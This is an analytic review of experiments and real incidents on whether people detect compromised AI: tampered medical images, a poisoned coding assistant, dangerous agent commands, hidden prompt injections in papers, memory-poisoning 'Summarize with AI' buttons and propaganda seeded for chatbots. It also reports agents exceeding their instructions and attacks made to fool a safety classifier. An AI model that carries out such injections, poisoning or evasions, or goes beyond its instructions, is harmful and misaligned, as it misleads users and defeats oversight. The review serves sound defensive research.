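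The drone result is more worrying than it first appears, because a crew succeeded if either person reported the hijacking. If the two had been equally likely to report it and had acted independently, each would have needed only a 23% chance of doing so for 41% of crews to succeed. Their chances were probably unequal, because the training had drawn the navigator's attention to the forbidden waypoint. The photographer may have assumed that watching the route was the navigator's job, and a second person adds little protection if they leave the checking to the first.

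Neither experiment included people working alone with the same compromised AI, so neither can show whether a group notices an attack sooner than an individual would. The experiments also did not track how suspicion passes between members, a process that the *TIP* model of second-hand trust would predict.

Groups appear to have more information than they use. GPT-4o-mini distributed the points noticeably better when the researchers gave it the trivia players' chat logs as well as the record of who had been right. The chat logs therefore contained additional information about who was likely to be right.

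*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) later showed that some language models could distinguish attacked from unattacked stretches of these games about four times in five without seeing the questions. Simple rules did not easily identify the attacks. But all the unattacked stretches came from the first ten rounds and all the attacked ones from the last 15, and no team had an assistant that had become less accurate by accident. The models may have learned to recognise an assistant that was getting worse, or a team that was losing patience with it, which would also happen if the assistant had broken without being attacked.

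## Studies of radiologists shown tampered images

The drone crews and trivia players were students with little specialist knowledge for checking the AI's answers. Radiologists spend years learning to read the same images the AI reads, so they should be harder to fool. How much their training helps depends on what the attacker changes. After a typical evasion attack, a radiologist can still see the tumour that the AI misses. But an attacker could instead change the visible anatomy by adding or erasing a tumour, which gives the radiologist and the AI the same false evidence.

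### Diagnosing from altered images

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) altered mammograms with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two neural networks train against each other, one altering images and the other trying to tell them from genuine ones. Three radiologists rated 60 small images, half of them altered, for the likelihood of cancer and judged whether each was genuine. They knew only that a computer had modified some of the images.

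The researchers scored the ratings by AUC, which here is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ratings score 1. The patient's original condition was the correct answer, so radiologists who believed altered images scored lower.

One radiologist's AUC was 0.85 on genuine images and 0.63 on altered ones (p = 0.06). The other two did about equally well on both, and could not tell which images were altered. In a second test, with 72 images that had three times as many pixels, all three did worse on the altered images (AUCs of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.60) than on the genuine ones (0.78, 0.77 and 0.84). But they recognised most of the altered images this time, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 for telling them from genuine ones.

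Becker and colleagues credit the higher resolution, which made grid-like flaws easier to see. But by then the radiologists also knew the results of the first test and roughly which flaws to expect, which may have helped just as much. Their cancer ratings stayed poor because they could recognise a fake without knowing what the original had looked like. At work they could have ordered a new mammogram, but the test did not include that option.

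In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues altered three-dimensional lung scans. Three radiologists first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had tampered with 60 of them. The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for signs of it in 20 more scans.

| Attack | Success when radiologists did not know | Success when they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cancer | 99.2% | 70% |
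| Removing cancer | 95.8% | 90% |

The radiologists read the scans carefully. In the first trial, they gave the right diagnosis in 59 of 60 readings of the 20 untampered scans. They also judged that a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The warning helped the radiologists detect added cancers, partly because one of them noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. It did little to help them detect removals, as the three radiologists correctly identified only two of the 30 they assessed and reported five removals where the attacker had removed nothing. The second trial had only five scans of each kind, so its percentages are imprecise.

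Mirsky and colleagues gave the same 80 scans to an AI that had won a major lung cancer detection competition in 2017. Their detailed results show that it found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and in four of the 30 with tumours removed, although they write that the attack fooled it completely. In the same results, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed, or 90%, which is lower than the 95.8% in the text. By that count, the warning did not change how often the radiologists missed removed tumours.

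### Learning to recognise fakes

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a diagnostic model and five breast radiologists on altered mammograms. Of the 363 original images that the model had classified correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1%) after a GAN altered them. Erasing cancer changed the model's diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and adding cancer changed it in 209 of 319. Erasing cancer may have worked more often because the model already tended to classify images as healthy, having found only 44 of the 74 real cancers.

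"Fooled" is a slightly odd word for a model that reports no cancer after the GAN has erased every sign of a tumour. The model has read the image correctly, but the image no longer matches the patient's condition. A radiologist looking at the same image would have the same problem.

The radiologists labelled each image as real, not real or unsure, and did not make diagnoses. They labelled 436 images first and 440 new ones later, and half of each set was fake. In between, they studied 100 examples with no explanation of what to look for. Each example showed a real image, its altered version and a third image of the differences between the two.

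| Experience | Fakes recognised, before and after | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the examples helped the four more experienced radiologists recognise fakes with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. The table supports this for only one of them, who had 12 years' experience. The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more fakes but also rejected about as many more real images, which suggests he or she became more suspicious rather than more skilled. The other two hardly changed on fakes, and the least experienced radiologist got worse. Average accuracy across all images was 64% both before and after the examples. The study had no control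 group that skipped the examples, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the changes.

Even the radiologist who improved would struggle in a clinic, where fakes would be rare. If ten of 10,000 mammograms were altered, she would catch about five and wrongly suspect roughly 300 genuine ones.

In a more recent study, Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists a mixture of real X-rays and entirely AI-generated ones, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Before mentioning fakes, the researchers asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual, and 41% brought up AI-generated images. Once they knew that some were fake, the radiologists averaged 75% accuracy at telling which, and experience made no difference. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that they identified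 the medical findings with about 92% accuracy in both real and fake images.

### No AI advice on the screen

Together, these experiments tested both radiologists and AI, but none had radiologists diagnose a tampered image while seeing an AI's advice. Becker and colleagues used no diagnostic AI, Mirsky and colleagues tested the AI and the radiologists separately, and Zhou and colleagues asked their radiologists only whether images were real.

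For the lung scans with added cancers, the missing result is fairly easy to guess. The AI and the radiologists were both wrong almost every time, so they would have agreed, and the radiologists would have had no reason to look again. The result for the mammograms is harder to predict, because Zhou and colleagues' model still gave the original diagnosis for 31% of the altered images. In those cases, its advice might have alerted a radiologist who believed the image. That would require the model to have given the original diagnosis on the same images that fooled the radiologists, and the radiologists to have listened to it.

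The radiologists also worked without earlier scans or medical records. Zhou and colleagues point out that such information can expose an entirely new image substituted for the original. It could also expose an added tumour, although patients do develop new tumours. A missing tumour is more suspicious, but only if someone already knew about it.

Researchers have also studied attacks on newer medical AI, but no one appears to have shown doctors an attacked medical model's output and recorded what they decided. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack designed to make a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, give a plausible but wrong diagnosis while the image still looks normal to a clinician. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) warns that altered chest X-rays could mislead radiologists, but it measures success by whether GPT-4.1 misclassifies them. *Prompt injection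 attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) and *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) are among the studies of prompt injection against vision-language models.

### Wrong advice about genuine images

The nearest substitute is research in which doctors see a genuine image alongside wrong advice. One such experiment comes close to an attack, because the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. In this 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six radiologists each read 200 mammograms.

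When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases. When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct reading to match the altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases. The second figure understates the switch fraction, the share of correct first readings they changed, because it is calculated over all cases, including those they first read incorrectly. If their first readings were right about 86% of the time, as their unaided readings were on the other cases, they changed about 39% of their correct readings.

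Both rates fell by about half when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But the heatmap phase came last, after they had already read the same mammograms twice. A heatmap might also not have matched a recommendation that the researchers had altered afterwards. An attacker who controlled the display could change both the heatmap and the recommendation.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found much larger effects. They told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a BI-RADS category for each of 50 mammograms, but the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

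| Experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging notes. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult anyway, so the suggestions may not have caused the whole difference. Experience clearly helped against wrong suggestions, but it did not help radiologists recognise fake images. Knowing what cancer looks like helps a radiologist reject bad advice about a genuine image, but it doesn't help them spot a good fake, because the fake looks like cancer too.

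*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided readings. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme read 60 cases, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of these (ten cancers) without the AI, but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases when using the AI.

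In 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had falsely marked, readers correctly cleared the patient 21% of the time alone and 39% of the time with the AI. That figure should have fallen if they were just following the marks. Readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both results, or the AI's scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

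False alarms swayed less experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

In a study of other hospital clinicians, the AI's errors were more like those of a backdoored model. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) asked clinicians in 13 US states to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a systematically biased model. Adding explanations to the biased predictions did not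 restore accuracy, even though a clinician who knew how to read them could have seen that the model relied on irrelevant features. One such feature was low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### Which results apply to an attack

The doctors in these experiments saw a genuine-looking image with a wrong answer beside it. An unsuspecting doctor would face the same situation if an attacker changed only the AI's advice or altered the image too faintly to see. The rate at which doctors followed wrong advice in the experiments is therefore a reasonable first estimate for such attacks. It is a poor estimate for tampering that visibly changes the image, where misdiagnosis is probably more common because the doctor's own reading supports the AI's error.

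The 14 cancers in Taib and colleagues' study were ones that a commercial AI had missed by itself, and readers working alone missed more than a quarter of them too. An attacker who made the AI miss cancers at random would also hide some obvious ones, which readers would be more likely to catch, but if the attacker could pick out the subtle cancers, the attack might do at least as much damage as the AI's natural errors did.

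The AI was also wrong unusually often in these experiments. A radiologist who sees an error in every third or fourth case has many chances to become wary. An attacker who wants to stay hidden might cause only one error in several hundred cases, and doctors might be more likely to accept it, especially after a long run of good advice. Dratsch and colleagues started with a short run of ten correct suggestions, but they did not test a group that started without it.

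Real screening also has safeguards that a single reader in an experiment lacks. In a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, described by DOTmed, an AI served as a third reader beside two radiologists. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, clinicians recalled the woman in 4.6% of cases, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had flagged it. An attacker who made the AI raise false alarms there would mostly have wasted the clinicians' time. Making the AI miss cancers would not have stopped the two radiologists from flagging them, if they read the images without relying on it. In a clinic where one radiologist reads with the AI's marks on the screen, a missing mark could do much more harm, because no one else would check the image.

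## Studies of programmers given insecure suggestions and dangerous commands

Insecure code usually works, so a programmer who only tests whether it does its job gets no sign that anything is wrong. For example, a login page that lets intruders read the customer database also lets customers log in. Programmers can, however, read every line that an AI assistant writes, which should make a bad suggestion easier to check than a scan with the tumour erased.

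### A poisoned coding assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) tested whether professional developers would catch insecure suggestions from a poisoned model. The 30 participants came from three companies and had an average of ten years' experience. Ten used a code generator, which writes a block of code from a description in English. Another ten used a completion tool, which suggests how to finish the line a person is typing. The last ten had no AI tool. The developers did not know that the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools.

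Each participant wrote three short programs. The first encrypted social security numbers, and the researchers checked whether it used a fixed key written into the program or a weak encryption mode that can reveal patterns in the data. The second looked up students in a database, and the third looked up internet addresses. Both could be vulnerable to injection, in which an outsider types commands where the program expects a name.

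| Flaw in the finished code | Generator | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The figures in brackets are the share of developers whose flaw came from accepting the poisoned suggestion. (The encryption figures for the group without a tool cover nine people, because one did not complete the task.)

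Accepting a poisoned suggestion does not always make code less secure. Nine of the ten developers with the generator accepted the insecure database query, but nine of the ten without any AI also wrote an insecure query. The attack therefore did not increase the number of insecure programs in that task, although an attacker might still prefer a flaw they chose. For the other three flaws, insecure code was 50 to 69 percentage points more common with the generator than with no tool.

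Each group had ten developers. The differences in encryption are probably real, but the difference in command injection, seven developers compared with two, could be chance (p = 0.07, Fisher's exact test). The completion group did not clearly differ from the group without a tool on any of the four flaws. Oh and colleagues report a much smaller p-value for the overall difference between the groups, but their test treats 118 results as if each came from a different person.

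### Why developers accepted the code

Most developers who used the generator skimmed its code and checked only that the output was right. Four of them were not confident that they understood the code they had submitted. One security specialist in the completion group said he was too rushed to make his code secure. He had chosen a safe encryption mode, but then ran into an unrelated error and accepted the weak mode while trying to fix it.

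Some developers resisted the suggestions, though not always for security reasons. One rejected most of the generator's code because he doubted it would work. He said he would happily use such a tool if he knew it was reliable, so a more reliable tool would have removed this protection. Another avoided the generator in one task because she felt seeing its answer first would stop her thinking of alternatives.

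Twelve of the 30 developers worked in security. Eight of the twelve had an AI tool, and all eight ended up with an insecure encryption key. One of them, who used the generator, protected the program against both kinds of injection but ran short of time and accepted the fixed key. Four specialists in each group are too few to show that expertise is useless, but these specialists clearly did not always apply what they knew.

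The groups that did better were partly lucky. Most developers with the completion tool began by searching the web, and when they pasted in a complete example, the tool had nothing left to suggest. Four of those without AI found the same web page, which happened to contain a secure example. Eight avoided command injection because the programming language's default setting was safe and they never considered changing it. If the most popular web page had contained insecure code, the group without AI might have done much worse.

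Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, about nine in ten of them students. About 51% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12% for code generators. But in the laboratory experiment, developers accepted far more poisoned code from the generator than from the completion tool. This may be because someone completing a line usually knows roughly what she wants to write, while someone who asks for a whole function may have nothing to compare it with. Although the survey and the experiment involved different people, the contrast is another reason not to judge how much people rely on a tool by how much they say they trust it.

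### No group with a clean assistant

The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so comparing the generator group with the group without a tool can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of having an AI assistant. A clean version of the same model might also have suggested insecure code. In an earlier test that Oh and colleagues cite, about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, were vulnerable without any attack.

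Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, show that people accept insecure code from an assistant. They randomly assigned 47 people, mostly students, to work with an unattacked assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model (33 people) or without one (14 people). In a database task, 36% of the assistant group wrote code open to injection, compared with 7% of the other group. In an encryption task, about half of the assistant group and a fifth of the other group wrote insecure code. Both differences were statistically significant. Results on a C programming task were mixed. In two further tasks, the assistant group wrote secure code less often, but the differences were not significant.

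People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did in every task. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted it less than those who wrote insecure code.

Adding a group with a clean assistant could greatly change the estimate of poisoning's effect. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the weak encryption mode appeared in 80% of programs written with the poisoned generator and 11% of those written without a tool. Poisoning would account for 60 points of that 69-point difference if a clean generator had led to 20%, but only 30 points if it had led to 50%.

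The results from Perry and colleagues cannot supply the missing number, because the two studies had very different rates of insecure code without AI. In one study, 7% of people working without AI wrote an insecure database query, and in the other 90% did. The effect of a clean assistant also varies. In Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 44 professional developers each completed one task with Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without it. Copilot raised the share who produced working code for the harder task from 45% to 91%, but it had no significant effect on security, and no one's solution was fully secure with or without it.

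That last result points to another difficulty in measuring an attack's effects. If every program already has at least one flaw, poisoning cannot increase the share of flawed programs, even if it adds a much more dangerous flaw. A study would also have to count the flaws or rate how serious they are.

### From suggestions to actions

Oh and colleagues used a generator based on CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. It displayed code in a pop-up window, and the code had no effect until the developer used it. Current coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (a newer product than the model Perry and colleagues tested), edit files and run commands themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use such agents, respondents reported a lighter workload but found supervision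 mentally demanding. Someone who reviews only the finished code will also miss some effects of an agent's actions, such as a private file being sent to a stranger.

Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (people could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, though the real share may be higher because the answers are self-reported.

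Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information about what the command would do. The paper examined only reports of problems, so it doesn't measure how often users prevented one by refusing a request.

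### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people catch a dangerous request. It compares human review with a classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic has a stake in the result because it sells Claude Code, which includes the classifier, and it published the results while announcing that it would turn the classifier on by default for most subscribers.

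Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. It calls them professional testers but gives no details of their programming experience. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

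The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943. People might do better if a classifier referred only a few doubtful cases to them, but this experiment did not test that.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The drop is consistent with repeated approvals wearing down attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If the late commands mostly reached people who had clicked quickly through the first 50 requests, those people may have been careless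 from the start.

The setting could also have made people less careful than they would be at work, because a mistake could not damage anything they owned. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would probably choose a less obvious one.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, offers some reassurance. It reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees. But the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review major changes to them.

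None of those 52 cases involved a deliberate attempt to fool the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to fool it, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. People took no part in that test, so it does not show whether they would have caught the attacks the classifier missed.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in normal use, up from 93% in its earlier article. The company considers this a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests, so a 97% approval rate could result from either careful or careless review.

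Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do not approve everything. But a person can reject a plan simply because she prefers a different approach. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention than either rate, because the researchers knew which requests people should have refused.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Flagged sessions also do not represent normal use.

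### People supervising an agent that an attacker has steered

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests from agents under the influence of prompt injection, whereas nobody had hijacked the agent in Anthropic's experiment with the testers. Each of 80 volunteers, recruited through social media, approved or refused 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing. Six were safe, and six would have broken a restriction the user had set.

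The 20 people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. Of the four interfaces tested, the one that led to the fewest unsafe approvals combined the request and the agent's relevant earlier steps in one summary. The 20 other people who used it approved 24% of the unsafe requests and 86% of the safe ones. People could therefore tell many unsafe requests from safe ones.

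*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how people handle an agent's ordinary failures when there is no attacker. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

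| Study | Source of the harmful requests | How common they were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | The agent's own overreach | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Prompt injection | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | A command planted by the researchers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

People were far less likely to stop harmful requests when those requests were rare. Rarity is a plausible cause, for the same reason that radiologists might accept a rare error more readily than a frequent one, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it was responsible. The table also cannot show whether attacks are harder to catch than ordinary failures, because the requests were so different.

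People may notice even less when an agent never asks them to approve anything. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete everyday and professional tasks with compromised agents. Among those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything unusual, counting "unsure" as noticing. The study had no group with an uncompromised agent, so some of those reports may have been false alarms. It also didn't measure whether people acted on the agent's output.

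Two of the tasks involved programming. In one, the agent assessed a job candidate's code, and 9.1% of the technical professionals and 13.5% of the other participants noticed something wrong. In the other, the agent recommended a malicious software package, and none of the professionals noticed the problem, while 8.1% of the others did. Li, Dai and colleagues argue that expertise can make people more vulnerable because experts concentrate on the quality of the work and take the agent's honesty for granted. The evidence for this is weak, since 13.5% and 8.1% correspond to five and three of the 37 other participants.

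Supervision can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on pages designed to manipulate their choices. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, people avoided more of the manipulation when they oversaw the agent, but their attention narrowed and the work became more mentally demanding. The pages targeted human users as well as the agent, so supervising Operator also put people at a distance from manipulation aimed at them.

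## Evidence from attacks on systems in use

The researchers who tested programmers and coding agents knew which suggestions were harmful and could see what each person did with them. Outside the laboratory, someone has to discover the attack, and by then there may be no record of what the user thought or decided.

Four cases are documented well enough to compare. Scientists hid instructions in their papers to sway AI-assisted reviewers. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies tried to plant instructions in AI assistants so that the assistants would recommend those companies. A Russian propaganda network may be writing for chatbots more than for readers. In the fourth case, false satellite signals mislead airliners. This case involves automation that is mostly not AI, but it has by far the best record of how people responded.

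| Case | What the attacker altered | Did the system's output change? | Did a person's decision change? | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Text that AI reviewing tools read | Yes in tests, by very different amounts | Unknown for instructions hidden by authors | Academic researchers |
| Recommendations | The memory of AI assistants | Sometimes, but there is no published rate | Unknown | Microsoft |
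| Propaganda | Web pages that chatbots use as sources | 5% or 33% of test answers repeated false claims, for disputed reasons | Unknown | A company that tracks misinformation, and academic researchers |
| Satellite navigation | Position and time signals | Yes | Yes | Air traffic controllers, pilots and simulator researchers |

### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers in a public archive with instructions for language models hidden in white text or tiny type. Ten told the model to give a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin doubts this, because a trap could have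 asked for something harmless or absurd, but all of these asked for praise.

Lin's count of eighteen is a minimum, because an author could hide an instruction in the version that goes to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin's search would miss those cases.

Tests of whether such instructions work have produced very different results. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a hidden request for a positive review with no negatives raised the average AI rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple instructions could raise acceptance to as high as 100%. But many of the models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers, which left little room for an attack to raise the rate.

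*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reduced this problem by focusing on papers that had scored below 8 without an attack. Under attack, several models gave much higher scores and softened their criticism, while OpenAI's GPT-5 family was far more resistant. Choosing papers for their low scores may exaggerate the effect slightly, since some would have scored higher on a second reading anyway. The wording of the attack's instruction mattered most, and repeating it did not reliably make the attack more effective.

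The effect of hidden instructions also depends on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin explicitly requested a negative review or critical comments, the instructions made no difference. A reviewer who asks an AI to find a paper's flaws may therefore be safer from manipulation than one who asks it to write the whole review.

None of these tests included a human reviewer who could have overruled the AI. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, came closer to testing this by accident. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by coincidence. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people, all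 of whom had agreed not to use language models.

Hidden text had therefore passed through an AI and a human reviewer into an official review 795 times. But the phrases were harmless, so even a careful reviewer would have had little reason to delete them. Unearned praise for a weak paper should be easier to notice, at least for a reviewer who has read the paper. A reviewer might also paste in the AI's text but still choose the score themselves. The organisers were looking for rule-breakers and did not measure whether the hidden text changed anyone's recommendation.

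The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but this share understates how often reviewers broke their promise. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use language models for some purposes. The trap could also miss violations. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always, and reviewers could have removed the phrases by rewriting the AI's text. The trap was also public knowledge for most of the review period, so it probably caught the least careful reviewers.

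The one clear record of a changed decision is an anecdote about another conference. NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, rejected a paper after finding the text in it because he thought the authors were cheating. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. An author who hides a request for praise also risks having a reviewer find it and reject a paper that would otherwise have passed.

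### Assistants that remember a company as a trusted source

The companies in Microsoft's investigation used an ordinary-looking button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request contains an instruction to summarize the page, followed by one to remember the company as a trusted source. If saved, the second instruction may affect the assistant's answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

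Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance. Free tools had made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. In real use, the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours that people had previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. Microsoft does not report how often the instructions changed recommendations. A saved memory is weak evidence of a changed recommendation, since the assistant might have named the company anyway, or might ignore the memory when the user asks about something else.

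The evidence about people is weaker still. Microsoft describes a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice, then adds: "This isn't a thought experiment." That is true of the attempts to plant instructions, but the finance chief and the provider are both invented. (Microsoft also sells the security software that it recommends for finding these links.)

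In the product experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the assistant spent a whole conversation promoting one product, so the results can't be used to estimate the effect of a single line in an assistant's memory about a trusted source. Such a line would probably influence users much less, although it could affect every later conversation on the subject.

Companies could learn more from records they already have. Microsoft has published a search that security teams can run to list the employees who clicked one of these links. The list would show who was exposed, but not what they later bought or what they would have bought otherwise.

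### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. The project's researchers call this "LLM grooming", but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they describe the intent only as potential.

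The best-known measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found much less. In April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

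The researchers argue that NewsGuard's figure was so much higher because it asked obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and because it counted answers that mentioned a false claim in order to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, so the criticism is hard to check.

Neither percentage is an estimate of what an ordinary user would see. All 34 citations in the second audit came in response to NewsGuard's questions or to questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The audit used only 13 questions, with 32 answers to each, so changing one question could have moved the 5% figure by as much as eight percentage points. Two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims came from one chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since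 replaced the models tested in both audits.

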